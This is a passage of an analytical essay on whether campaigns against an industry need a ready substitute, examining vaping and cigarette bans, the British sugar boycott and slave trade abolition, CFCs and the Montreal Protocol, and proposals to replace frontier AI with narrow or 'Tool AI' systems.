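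So far there is little sign that e-cigarettes have made smoking more acceptable to young people. Hallingberg, Maynard and colleagues (2019), in *Have e-cigarettes renormalised or displaced youth smoking?*, examined surveys of 248,324 British teenagers aged about 13 and 15. Acceptance of smoking fell faster after e-cigarettes began to spread around 2010. If they had renormalised smoking, it should have fallen more slowly or risen. In 1999, 70% of those surveyed thought it was OK to try a cigarette, compared with 27% in 2015. The decline in regular smoking did slow slightly after 2010, but the declines in drinking and cannabis use slowed more, and e-cigarettes are unlikely to explain those.

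The British data end in 2015, before disposable vapes became popular. Vu, Sun and colleagues' *Trends in Social Norms Toward Cigarette Smoking and E-cigarette Use* (2025) estimates that the share of American 12- to 17-year-olds who thought most people disapproved of smoking rose from 73% in 2015–16 to 81% in 2021. The share who thought most people disapproved of vaping rose from 55% to 75%. Smoking did not become more acceptable, and the stigma seems to have spread to vaping.

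A Scottish study, *Adolescents’ perceptions of tobacco accessibility and smoking norms and attitudes*, reached the opposite conclusion because teenagers who used e-cigarettes had more positive attitudes to smoking. But teenagers who already think well of smoking may be more likely to try vaping, so this is weaker evidence than the national trends.

Nicotine alternatives have more clearly divided anti-smoking campaigners. In *Delphi consensus methodology to gauge expert perspectives on smoking prevention*, a panel of Italian experts could not agree on whether smokers should use them to reduce harm. Shapiro, who supports these products, compares health organisations that oppose them to climate change deniers. *New editor at the most exciting time in tobacco control*, an editorial in *Tobacco Control*, urges governments to plan an end to commercial cigarette sales whatever they think of newer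 products. Campaigners can then work together on a ban without agreeing on a substitute.

### When does a less harmful product do more harm?

Both sides of this dispute can be right in different conditions, as the economists Cawley and Dragone (2023), in *Harm Reduction*, show with a mathematical model. A person chooses how much to smoke (*c*) and how much to vape (*v*). Both habits build up an addiction and damage health:

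change in addiction = *c* + *a* × *v* − recovery

change in health damage = *c* + *h* × *v* + *w* × addiction − recovery

Here *a* is how much vaping adds to addiction compared with smoking, and *h*, which is less than 1, is its direct harm compared with smoking. Addiction itself adds further damage at the rate *w*. Both addiction and damage fade if the person stops.

Vaping affects smoking in two opposing ways. It satisfies some of the desire for a cigarette, but it also maintains the addiction that makes cigarettes attractive. The result depends on how addictive vaping is and how closely it replaces smoking. For people who take up vaping, the model gives these long-run results:

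| How addictive vaping is | A smoker's cigarette use | A smoker's health damage | A person who did not smoke before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly | Falls | Falls | Vapes, with some damage |
| Moderately | Falls | Rises | Vapes, with some damage |
| Highly | Rises | Rises | Vapes and smokes, with more damage |

In the middle row, smokers cut down on cigarettes but vape so much that their health gets worse. The boundaries between the rows also depend on the product. The more closely vaping replaces smoking, the more addictive vaping can be before it backfires. Whether people vape at all depends on how enjoyable it is after allowing for its price and future harm.

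Cawley and Dragone cite studies finding that people smoke more when taxes make vaping more expensive. This suggests that vaping is mildly or moderately addictive in the model's sense, so it reduces smoking. But in some of the model's scenarios, a smoker who takes up vaping smokes more at first and eventually gives up cigarettes, so early results can mislead.

The model follows one person, but a country contains both smokers and people who would never have smoked. If, for illustration, smoking does 1 unit of harm and vaping does 0.2, a smoker who switches completely avoids 0.8 units and a non-smoker who starts vaping suffers 0.2. The country is better off if fewer than four non-smokers start vaping for every smoker who switches. If one in ten of those new vapers ended up smoking instead, the average harm to each would be 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28, and the limit would fall to just under three.

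If most smokers switch to vapes or other nicotine products, a cigarette ban could become easier or harder to win. Fewer smokers would be left to oppose it, but fewer people would die from cigarettes, and politicians may see less need to act. The model does not include public opinion, so it cannot show which effect is stronger.

### Five countries

A comparison of five countries shows no tendency for cigarette laws to be stricter where people use nicotine alternatives more. We would expect that tendency if the alternatives led to bans.

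| Country | Nicotine alternatives | Law on cigarette sales |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Snus and pouches are popular | Adults may buy them |
| Japan | Heated tobacco is popular, but nicotine vapes are banned | Adults may buy them |
| Australia | Only pharmacies may sell vapes | Adults may buy them |
| New Zealand | More people use alternatives than smoke | Parliament passed a gradual ban, then repealed it |
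| Britain | More people use alternatives than smoke | Nobody born from 2009 onwards may buy them, starting in 2027 |

Sweden has perhaps come closest to replacing cigarettes with other nicotine products. Daily smoking fell from 16% in 2003 to 4.8% in 2025, although a quarter of the population still used nicotine every day, according to PhilSTAR Life's *Sweden hits smoke-free goal of under 5% daily smokers* (2026). How much snus contributed to this fall is less clear. *Swedish tobacco policy* reports that the share of Swedes using snus daily stayed at around 11–13% until 2021, while smoking kept falling, and that smokers have had free help to quit since 1998. This suggests that other policies also mattered, although smokers who switched to snus could have replaced older users who died or gave up, keeping the share stable.

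Smoking in Sweden may be more common than these figures suggest. When researchers compared surveys with sales, people reported smoking only about half the cigarettes sold, according to Cancerfonden's *Swedish Tobacco Policy*. Some smokers may be embarrassed to admit how much they smoke, in which case the stigma would make the substitute look more successful than it is.

The R Street Institute's *Ending the Cigarette Century* treats Japan, Sweden and New Zealand as models for ending smoking faster, though none of them currently has a law to end cigarette sales. The think tank favours nicotine alternatives, and its examples suggest that a market can move away from a product without a ban. In Japan, much of the substitution has been from cigarettes to heated tobacco, which tobacco companies sell.

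Australia has tried to limit vapes to people using them to quit smoking, but its strict rules did not stop young people from vaping. *Electronic cigarette social norms among adolescents in New South Wales, Australia* reports that the share of 12- to 17-year-olds who had ever vaped rose from 14% in 2017 to 30% in 2022–23. Australia also has a large illegal trade in both vapes and cigarettes, so smokers can often evade the rules on either product.

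South Africa shows how quickly such a trade can undermine a ban. The government banned all tobacco sales for about 20 weeks during the COVID-19 pandemic. Within weeks the media reported that illegal cigarettes were widely available, and an online survey of more than 12,000 people indicated that most smokers had not quit, according to *Quitting behavior during the tobacco sales ban in South Africa*. This was a sudden emergency measure, so it is weak evidence about a ban that smokers have years to prepare for.

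A New Zealand law that came into force in January 2023 would have removed most of the nicotine from cigarettes, closed most tobacco outlets and ended sales to people born after 2008. A new government repealed all three measures in February 2024, before any had taken effect. Nicotine alternatives were already available and popular, but that was not enough to save the law.

Most of the measures were popular too. Nip, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *Support for and likely impacts of endgame measures*, surveyed people in 2020–21 who smoked or had recently quit. Among those with an opinion, 83% supported ending sales to the next generation, 75% supported very low nicotine cigarettes and only 35% supported closing shops. The difficulty of giving up cigarettes can explain the gap between the highest and lowest figures, because the generational ban would not have applied to these people, while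 closing shops would have made cigarettes harder for them to buy. It does not explain why so many supported very low nicotine cigarettes, though 19% had no opinion on that measure and few had ever tried such cigarettes.

Even in a country where vapes were easy to buy, only 14% of smokers expected to switch to vaping if cigarettes contained very little nicotine. Another 13% expected to quit entirely and 18% to smoke less.

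### Did vaping help Britain pass its ban?

Britain's Tobacco and Vapes Act became law on 29 April 2026. From 1 January 2027, shops may not sell tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, however old that person becomes. The ban also covers heated tobacco, according to the NHS's *What is the new law on tobacco* (2024), a web page updated in November 2026. Heated tobacco is the most popular substitute for cigarettes in Japan. Adults of any age may still buy vapes and nicotine pouches.

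The oldest people affected will turn 18 on the day the ban starts. Until then they are too young to buy cigarettes legally, so nobody loses an existing right to buy them. Current adult smokers can continue as before. Parliament avoided most of the disruption by exempting the people who would have had to quit, which made a substitute much less necessary than it would be for an immediate ban.

Vaping could still have helped. *Harm Reduction Implications of Vaping Overtaking Smoking in Great Britain* argues that vaping worked well alongside traditional policies, because it spread while Britain was introducing plain packaging and raising tobacco taxes. Smokers who switched to vaping also had less reason to oppose a law against cigarettes, and ministers could say they were not banning nicotine for adults.

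Supporters of the Act mostly made a different argument. When it became law, Greg Fell, president of the Association of Directors of Public Health, said that protecting young people from addiction would save thousands of lives. His statement, reproduced in *Tobacco & Vapes Bill receives Royal Assent* (Partridge, 2026), does not mention vapes as a replacement for cigarettes.

The government presented vaping partly as another danger to children. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Under-18 sales ban extended to nicotine products and all vapes* (2026) estimates that more than a million children have tried vaping and more than 370,000 vape regularly. Since October 2026, the Act has banned free samples and vending machines, as well as the sale of nicotine pouches and nicotine-free vapes to under-18s. The government intends to ban advertising from June 2027. It still advises adult smokers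 that vaping is less harmful than smoking and can help them quit.

Such restrictions were popular. In a poll for the campaign group Action on Smoking and Health (ASH), 78% of people supported a ban on sweet names, cartoons and bright colours on vape packaging, according to ASH's *Public support for a smokefree society*. Vapes may therefore have made the whole bill easier to pass because they worried parents, as well as because they gave smokers a substitute for cigarettes.

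Support for the generational ban itself was weaker. ASH's *Public support for Government action on tobacco in Great Britain* reports that in 2023 half of British adults supported raising the age of sale by one year every year and a quarter opposed it. Opponents got a different result with a different question. The IEA's *Support for smoking ban is paper thin* cites a poll for a smokers' rights group in which 64% thought that people who are legally adults at 18 should be able to buy tobacco. Neither poll shows how many people would have answered differently if vapes had not existed.

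The Australian state of Tasmania was considering a generational ban in 2015, when it was illegal to sell nicotine vapes in Australia. Tasmania did not adopt the ban, but its example shows that politicians could take the proposal seriously without a legal substitute.

### What happens when cigarette makers sell the substitute?

Vapes and heated tobacco are less likely than heat pumps to give campaigners reliable commercial allies, because tobacco companies sell many of them.

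Cigarette companies once saw nicotine gum as a threat. UCSF's *From Threat to Opportunity* (2017) uses internal documents from seven companies to describe how their attitude changed. They had begun investing in other forms of nicotine in the 1950s but held back, partly because they feared attracting regulators. By 1992 they had concluded that gum and patches alone did not help smokers quit. They also knew that many people used these products to get through times when they could not smoke, so the products posed little threat to cigarette sales.

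After the US Food and Drug Administration gained authority over cigarettes in 2009, tobacco companies had less to lose by entering the market for nicotine replacement therapy. They worked hard to develop and sell it, and aimed to control the market for all nicotine products. By 2017, RJ Reynolds and Philip Morris were selling nicotine gum and lozenges. The researchers, who want tighter regulation, conclude that the companies don't mind how people get their nicotine as long as they keep buying it.

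Selling alternatives also gave the industry a new way to talk to governments. *A thematic analysis of tobacco industry responses to the Scottish Government's consultation* found that most companies said their e-cigarettes were only for current and former smokers. But they also promoted using e-cigarettes alongside tobacco, which is not a good way to quit. The study cites earlier research that found tobacco companies used the language of harm reduction to present themselves as partners of scientists and policymakers. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* argues that vapes and heated tobacco help repair the industry's damaged image and distract politicians from measures against cigarettes.

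These critics describe the companies' aims, but there is much less evidence that the public has forgiven the companies. In the American survey by Fix and colleagues, 65% of smokers thought tobacco companies were insincere when they offered customers information to help them quit. The survey took place in 2009–10, before most of the companies' investment in alternatives, so it shows that their reputation was poor beforehand but not whether it later improved. In Britain, at least, selling vapes did not give the industry enough influence to stop Parliament from banning cigarettes for the next generation.

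A company with a profitable vape business would lose less from a cigarette ban than one that sells only cigarettes, so it might resist less. But it can earn money from both products as long as both are legal. Campaigners who recommend its vapes may end up promoting a company they want the public to despise.

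## Have industries been condemned before a good substitute existed?

In the 1780s and 1790s, much of the British public came to condemn the slave trade, although slave plantations grew most of the sugar sold in Britain and the planters had no equally profitable way to grow it. This counts heavily against the claim that an industry can be stigmatised only once a good substitute exists. The campaign against chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that damaged the ozone layer, is less clear-cut. When American consumers turned against CFC spray cans in the 1970s, cheap replacements were already on sale. No such replacement existed for the CFCs in refrigerators when governments agreed to limit CFCs in 1987, but chemical companies thought they could develop one within about five years.

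### The sugar boycott

The British campaign against the slave trade began with religious conviction. In 1783, 273 Quakers signed the first petition asking Parliament to abolish the trade. A small group of Quakers then placed antislavery articles in newspapers across the country, often anonymously, to make their views seem widely shared. Julie Holcomb's history of the boycotts, *Moral Commerce*, quotes the historian Christopher Brown's warning that nobody will ever know how many of the antislavery statements printed between 1783 and 1787 came from this group. Newspapers are therefore a poor guide to when public opinion changed. But Brown concludes that by the 1780s condemning slavery had become the mark of an "enlightened, humane Christian". People who wanted to reform Parliament joined the cause to improve their reputation.

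In April 1791 the House of Commons rejected a bill to abolish the slave trade. Three months later William Fox, a Baptist printer, published a pamphlet urging people to stop buying Caribbean sugar and rum. He calculated that a family using five pounds of sugar a week could prevent the enslavement or murder of one person by giving it up for 21 months. One scholar estimates that printers produced at least 250,000 copies in two years, which would make it the most widely distributed pamphlet of the century.

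Thomas Clarkson, a leading abolitionist, estimated that 300,000 Britons joined the boycott of slave-grown sugar, while *Moral Commerce* puts the number at nearly half a million. Both figures are rough. Great Britain had about 10.5 million people at its first census in 1801, so perhaps 3–5% of the population took part. Many more people probably disapproved of the slave trade but kept consuming the sugar.

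Boycotters had several substitutes, none of them very good. Some bought sugar from India, but British trade policy favoured Caribbean sugar, and *East Indian Sugar* (Tatke, 2021) questions whether Indian sugar was ever made by free labour either. American abolitionists, who later copied the boycott, exchanged recipes for baking with honey, maple syrup and maple sugar, according to Vassar College's *Abolitionists and Free Produce*. People could also drink their tea unsweetened. Fox called sugar a luxury that habit had turned into a household essential. Most people could live without it, as they could without tobacco, so the boycott is weak evidence about products that meet a more basic need.

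### Did Britain need the slave trade?

Planters and the British state had much more to lose from abolition than people who drank tea did.

| Who | What abolition threatened | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Sugar buyers | A cheap, familiar sweetener | Indian sugar, honey or nothing |
| Planters | The supply of captives from Africa, and later all slave labour | The people they already enslaved, and later paid workers |
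| The state | Trade, tax revenue and an advantage over rival empires | Other trade and industry, if the Caribbean was losing its importance |

Historians disagree mainly about the last row. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams argued that Britain abolished the slave trade in 1807, and slavery in its colonies in the 1830s, because the Caribbean was becoming less important to an industrial economy. If he was right, the state had a kind of substitute, since factories and other markets were replacing the wealth from the plantations.

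Drescher (1977), in *Econocide*, argued almost the opposite, that British slavery was at the height of its potential in 1807 and that a mobilised public forced the government to act against the country's economic interests. The title refers to this self-inflicted damage.

Most historians now side with Drescher about 1807, though a minority still defend the theory of decline. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books concluded that *Econocide* had undercut a vital part of Williams's thesis. The reviewer also discussed a book by David Eltis that extends Drescher's case but can be read as reformulating some of Williams's main points. Williams's separate argument, that slavery helped to pay for Britain's industrial revolution, has found new supporters and does not depend on the Caribbean having declined.

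If Drescher is right, the slave trade is a strong counterexample to the claim that a substitute is necessary. It also counts against the narrower claim that a substitute is needed to turn stigma into law, because Parliament banned a valuable trade that had no equally good replacement. But a weaker form of Williams's idea could still be true. A rich country can afford to give up a valuable, growing trade that makes up only a modest part of its economy.

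Parliament reduced the cost of abolition in other ways too. In 1806 it banned British merchants from supplying captives to foreign colonies, which abolitionists could present as a way to weaken France during the Napoleonic Wars. The 1807 law let planters keep the people they already enslaved. When Parliament voted to end slavery itself in 1833, it paid the owners £20 million and made most of the people it freed keep working for them for several years. This compensation reduced the planters' losses, much as a substitute would have, at the expense of taxpayers and the people the planters had enslaved.

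### Spray cans

Refrigerator makers adopted CFCs around 1930 to replace coolants that were poisonous or flammable. The new gases were so cheap, stable and safe to handle that companies soon used them in spray cans, foam and air conditioners, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which protects people from the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer.

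Molina and Rowland called for a boycott and a ban on CFC deodorants, hairsprays and similar products. These accounted for about half of the world's emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals, weighted by the damage they do, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018). Consumers could easily switch to pumps, roll-ons, sticks or sprays that used other gases. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission reported in 1977 that products without CFCs typically cost 8 to 19 cents less. A ban would leave at least half of the 2.4 billion spray cans sold in the US each year unaffected.

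In 1975 SC Johnson, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and it advertised the change. Gillette and others followed. Andersen and colleagues write that almost every American company had switched before the government banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Official figures suggest a slower change. The US Environmental Protection Agency's press release *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) reports that CFC emissions from sprays fell 41%, from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977. The ban exempted products that seemed to have no good alternative, such as some asthma inhalers, as the narrow version of the substitute claim would predict.

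But the cheaper products had not driven out CFC sprays on their own. They made CFC sprays easy to condemn, but American consumers abandoned the sprays only after scientists had given them a reason to. Most of Europe had the same alternatives and kept using CFC sprays. European companies even sold CFC-free sprays in the United States while their industry at home denied that alternatives were available. In 1987 sprays still accounted for more than a third of the world's use of ozone-depleting chemicals.

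### What could replace the gas in a refrigerator?

American manufacturers used CFCs in all 8.2 million refrigerators and freezers they made in 1987. In March 1988 the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that DuPont, the world's largest CFC maker, thought alternatives for refrigeration were at least five years away. The leading candidate, HFC-134a, contained no chlorine but still had to pass safety tests. DuPont had recently found that a promising replacement for another CFC, used as a solvent in electronics, was highly toxic to laboratory animals.

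DuPont had identified HFC-134a as a possible replacement in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980, Dialogue Earth reports. But nobody was selling it for refrigerators when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987.

The Montreal Protocol required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1998, and restricted trade with countries that did not join. Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, says that its targets were at first beyond the best available technology. He was the chief American negotiator, so he had some reason to stress how bold the treaty was. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, describes a less daunting task, because companies could make large cuts by changing sprays, recycling CFCs and wasting less of them. They already produced a less harmful gas, HCFC-22, on a large scale,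 though it could not replace CFCs in every use. Only a complete phase-out required new chemicals for refrigerators and car air conditioners.

Governments agreed to that phase-out in 1990, when HFC-134a was close to commercial production. A year earlier, President George H. W. Bush had said the United States would stop using CFCs by 2000, "provided that safe substitutes are available". Governments were therefore willing to limit CFCs while a substitute was still uncertain, but they agreed to a complete ban only once one looked more likely.

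### Why did DuPont change its mind?

DuPont resisted limits on CFCs for about a decade and then supported them. The table draws on *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) and the trade publication ACHR News.

| Date | DuPont's position on CFCs | Its work on substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–79 | Opposed limits, but promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat | Spent about $70 million |
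| 1980–81 | Helped to found a lobby group against further American limits | Ended the programme |
| 1986 | Supported an international limit on production | Restarted the programme |
| 1987 | Supported the Montreal Protocol | Continued |
| March 1988 | Promised to stop making CFCs altogether | Spent over $30 million that year and over $45 million the next |
| 1991 | Encouraged the American government to speed up the phase-out | Launched its first HFC refrigerants |

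DuPont stopped researching substitutes for CFCs around 1981 because they would have cost two to five times as much and new regulation looked unlikely. Richard Heckert, later the company's chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete". No customer would pay more for them while CFCs were legal.

DuPont's leaders said they changed their minds because of the science. British researchers reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, and in March 1988 an international panel found that the ozone layer was thinning over the northern hemisphere too. Within two weeks, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs. One executive testified that nobody had discussed the financial effect that week.

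Maxwell and Briscoe think money also mattered. The collapse of the American market for CFC sprays had left manufacturers with too many factories, and CFCs were no longer very profitable. The new chemicals would be harder to make, so DuPont would face fewer competitors and could charge more. But it could sell them only if governments restricted CFCs everywhere, since otherwise European companies would undercut it. This commercial interest is compatible with concern about the ozone layer, and explains why DuPont could act on that concern so quickly. The consumer boycott of the 1970s may also have helped unintentionally, by making CFCs less worth defending.

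Manufacturers can afford a substitute that costs ten times as much if it is a small part of the whole product's cost. DuPont expected CFC substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much as CFCs, and a panel convened by EPA in 1987 estimated that they would cost three to five times as much to produce. CFCs then sold for roughly $1.50 a kilogram, so a gas ten times as expensive would add about $6.75 to the cost of a refrigerator that contained half a kilogram. Manufacturers also had to redesign compressors and other parts, but they could spread that expense over several years.

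### Did the treaty create the substitutes?

Dugoua tested whether the Montreal Protocol led to more research on replacements. She counted how many American patents and scientific articles mentioned any of 14 promising CFC substitutes. For comparison, she did the same for other industrial chemicals that had nothing to do with the ozone layer. The basic calculation is

effect = change for CFC substitutes − change for comparison chemicals.

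This removes any general growth in chemical research. She estimates that the treaty increased patents by 400% and articles by 500%. Another method, which weights the comparison chemicals to match the substitutes' earlier history more closely, gives increases of about 135% for patents and about 180% for articles.

Dugoua found that patents rose gradually after governments signed the treaty, and that the rise became statistically significant only in 1989. This is evidence against some writers' argument that the industry supported the treaty because it already had substitutes. If companies had been hiding finished inventions, they should have rushed to patent them as soon as governments signed. Patents also rose about as much for chemicals that are not used in consumer products, so pressure from shoppers probably wasn't the main cause.

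The study is good evidence that expected regulation led to the development of substitutes, but it does not show that the treaty alone was responsible. DuPont restarted its research in 1986, when it already expected limits, and the scientific evidence became much stronger soon after the signing. Patents also measure research rather than products on sale. Still, the order of events is nearly the reverse of what the strong substitute claim requires. Governments helped to create a market for these substitutes by restricting the competing product, much as they had helped to create one for solar panels by subsidising them.

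Falkner adds that regulation alone can't explain how quickly different industries changed. Electronics companies had insisted they needed CFC-113 to clean circuit boards, and chemical companies thought it would be the hardest CFC to replace. Yet world consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. AT&T helped develop a cleaner made from citrus fruit, and other companies found ways to make circuit boards that did not need cleaning. Refrigerator makers, who worked closely with the chemical industry, waited for it to supply a new gas. The refrigeration and air conditioning industry used about 420,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals in 1985 and over 480,000 in 1990.

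Campaigners even produced one substitute themselves. HFCs do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 1992 Greenpeace worked with a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer to build ten refrigerators cooled by hydrocarbons. Other German manufacturers had rejected hydrocarbon cooling and campaigned against it, but by 1996 it had 90% of the German market for household refrigerators.

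The successful replacements for CFCs were often quite unlike them. Andersen and colleagues report that by 2017 related chemicals such as HFCs had replaced ozone-depleting chemicals in only about 15% of their former uses. Companies had dealt with the rest by using different technologies, preventing leaks or doing without. Anyone looking for a direct replacement in 1987 would have missed most of these solutions.

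### Little lasting disgrace

CFCs are weaker evidence about stigma than about bans, because the public turned against the product much more than against the companies that made it. Some campaigners did try to disgrace the companies. The hostile case study *Du Pont* accuses the company of denial and delay, and cites a 1975 report that its chairman had called the ozone theory "a science fiction tale". In 1989 Greenpeace activists climbed cranes at a Frankfurt factory owned by Hoechst, Germany's largest CFC producer. Hoechst had already promised to stop making CFCs, but campaigners kept targeting it for years.

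DuPont fared better. Officials and environmentalists praised it when it announced its CFC phase-out in 1988, and the company later cited the phase-out as its main example of corporate environmentalism. DuPont could recover its reputation because it made many other products and could also sell the replacement. A company that sells only the condemned product cannot recover this way. The CFC makers' cooperation probably made the ban easier to win, but it also gave campaigners less reason to stigmatise them.

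Several other conditions made up for the lack of a ready substitute for refrigerants. Manufacturers had years to adapt, and trade restrictions protected them from competitors in countries outside the treaty. From 1990, richer countries paid into a fund to help poorer ones switch. Fewer than half a dozen major producers dominated the industry, so negotiators had few companies to win over, and those companies had the money to develop new chemicals.

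### The campaigns nobody remembers

The slave trade and CFCs are well-known cases partly because the campaigns against them succeeded. Dugoua calls the Montreal Protocol one of the "rare success stories" of international environmental cooperation. Such cases can still refute the strongest version of the claim, that an industry can never be stigmatised without a good substitute, but they can badly mislead anyone estimating how much a substitute helps.

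Suppose activists run 100 campaigns against products with good substitutes and 100 against products without them. If 30 of the first group succeed and only five of the second, a good substitute makes success six times as likely. A historian who studied only the 35 successes would find five without a good substitute and might conclude that campaigners don't need one, because the study would leave out the 95 campaigns that failed without one.

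The American sugar boycott is one of the less famous failures. Abolitionists began forming "free produce" associations around 1829, and avoided slave-grown sugar, cotton and coffee. The Conversation reports that American consumers were less successful than British ones at pressuring the sugar industry, and Zócalo Public Square titled its article *How Abolitionists Fought—and Lost—the Battle with America's Sweet Tooth*. Americans had maple sugar and honey, so a lack of substitutes for sugar cannot fully explain the failure. Cotton was harder to replace, and slavery was far more important to the American economy than to the British one.

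Failed campaigns can also make substitutes look more necessary than they are. If governments had not acted against CFCs, DuPont would have had little reason to resume the research it abandoned around 1981, and refrigerator makers might still be saying that CFCs had no affordable replacement. A historian would then blame the campaign's failure on the lack of a substitute, even though a successful campaign would have led to one.

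## How much of what people want from frontier AI could narrow tools supply?

People who worry about AI disagree about whether frontier AI has any substitute. Some argue that institutions could sell their fossil fuel shares because solar panels and batteries were becoming cheap, but that frontier AI has no comparable substitute, so divestment and boycotts will achieve little unless governments step in. Others say AI is itself just a substitute, competing with specialised software and with the people who used to review legal documents or do personnel work. They add that investment and opinion reinforce each other, so a less popular AI industry would attract less money and be easier to regulate.

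The first view gets the history partly wrong, because the divestment campaign began before solar power was cheap. It is also too strong, since offices managed without ChatGPT until late 2022. But hiring programmers and clerks to do the AI's work would often cost a company far more than using the AI, so they are a poor substitute.

Narrow AI, a less dangerous kind built for one task or domain, is a more promising substitute. It already supplies some of the benefits people hope for, especially in science and transport. But it is a much poorer replacement for the general-purpose agents that employers are buying, and it cannot provide the general automation investors are betting on.

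### Five things people want

The most familiar use of frontier AI is chat. People ask a chatbot to explain a medical letter, draft an email or help with homework. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap*.

Employers increasingly want agents, which carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. In *OpenAI年化收入提速*, written for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, Zhao reports that OpenAI's executives credited its rapid growth in July 2026 to its GPT-5.6 models, an agent for businesses called ChatGPT Work, and a programming tool called Codex. Zhao also describes Claude Code, another programming tool, as the main reason for the surge in revenue at OpenAI's rival Anthropic. OpenAI's sales to businesses more than doubled between July and late September, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. However, the share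 of revenue that comes from agents is unclear, and executives at both companies had a reason to promote their newest products because the companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

Anthropic's total revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). An S-1 is the prospectus an American company files before going public. Anthropic took in another $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

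OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a year) was $50 billion in October, while Anthropic's third quarter implies $67 billion a year. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that the two companies count revenue differently. If a customer pays $100 for AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100, while OpenAI records only its own share of some such sales. By Anthropic's method, OpenAI's figure would be about $70 billion.

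Researchers want help with discoveries, and governments want military advantage. Neither need has a reliable public price. Investors want AI that can do most of the work people are now paid to do, which is a larger goal than either of these.

| What people want | Who wants it most | Rough scale in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistance | The public | 1.2 billion weekly users at OpenAI alone |
| Coding and office agents | Employers | A main source of growth at two companies that each sell roughly $70 billion of AI a year |
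| Scientific discovery | Researchers and patients | No separate revenue figure |
| Military advantage | Governments | No reliable public total |
| General automation | Investors | A reported target valuation of $1.5–2 trillion for Anthropic |

A customer who leaves one AI company for another has not found a substitute in the relevant sense, because they still depend on the kind of product that campaigners want to condemn. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, told staff that heavy users of Claude Code were running up large bills and looking for alternatives, by which he meant products like Codex. Cheap Chinese models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 are another option. Customers who switch to any of these are only changing suppliers, like the shoppers who swapped South African wine for Chilean.

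### What would Aguirre forbid?

Anthony Aguirre makes the most detailed case for a substitute in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) by its combination of autonomy (acting independently), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (competence at cognitive work). He would forbid systems that combine all three at or above the level of top human experts.

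| Properties a system has | Examples | How Aguirre would treat it |
|---|---|---|
| High autonomy only | A bot that bids in auctions | Allow it, as one of the least worrying kinds |
| High generality only | A small language model | The same |
| High intelligence only | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | The same |
| Two of the three | A clever, general system that only answers questions | Allow it, with major efforts to manage the risk |
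| All three | AGI and superintelligence | Forbid it |

He calls the permitted systems Tool AI. This category is much broader than narrow AI and could include fairly general chatbots. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the essay, also allows developers to combine several AI systems with ordinary software into a general, capable system, provided that people can follow and control what it does.

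Control in this proposal requires people to make the important decisions themselves, and developers to supply a guarantee for any system that acts on its own. The guarantee consists of the probability that something will go wrong and a reason to believe that number. A developer might, for instance, prove mathematically that a person can always shut the system down. Aguirre concedes that researchers can so far produce such proofs only for short programs and simple properties, though he expects AI to make this much easier.

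Aguirre proposes that governments enforce the limits mainly through hard caps on the computation companies use to train and run AI systems, with checks built into the specialised chips. Developers of systems with all three properties would be strictly liable for any harm, while makers of weaker or more controllable systems would get some legal protection. This protection is meant to encourage companies to build the substitute, much as Norway's tax exemption encouraged drivers to buy electric cars.

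He claims that Tool AI can supply "(almost) everything humanity wants". He argues that people have barely begun to use existing systems, and that human experts with better tools can do much of the research people expect from AGI. For example, he sees no need for an artificial nuclear physicist because the world already has human ones. He concedes that cures for diseases would take longer, but says humanity can still build AGI once it knows how to do so safely, and that "almost everyone" will live to benefit.

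That last point is too optimistic if the wait is long. *The Hopium Wars*, a 2024 essay by Max Tegmark, another co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, suggests that waiting a couple of decades for beneficial AGI would be worthwhile. About 60 million people die each year, so more than a billion would die in that time. AGI might not have saved most of them, and Tegmark and Aguirre think rushing could kill everyone. Still, someone with an incurable disease would lose much more by waiting than a healthy person would, and may reasonably disagree that slower research gives them almost everything they want.

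Tegmark makes the same claim about coverage with a looser definition. *The Hopium Wars* defines tool AI as any AI that people can control and that helps them achieve specific goals. It counts existing military AI as tool AI because commanders do not want to lose control of it, but that doesn't show they can keep control. The definition also makes the claim almost impossible to refute, because any useful system that turns out to be controllable counts as a tool. Aguirre's three properties at least let someone ask whether a particular product would be legal.

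### Could many services replace one general agent?

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argues that AI developers can supply the work people need as a large collection of services, each of which performs a limited task. On his view, people do not need a single artificial mind with goals of its own.

In Drexler's model, a system can have broad knowledge and still do a narrow job. Translation is his example of a safe service that could become superhuman. A good translator needs to know a great deal about the world, but it can use all that knowledge just to translate.

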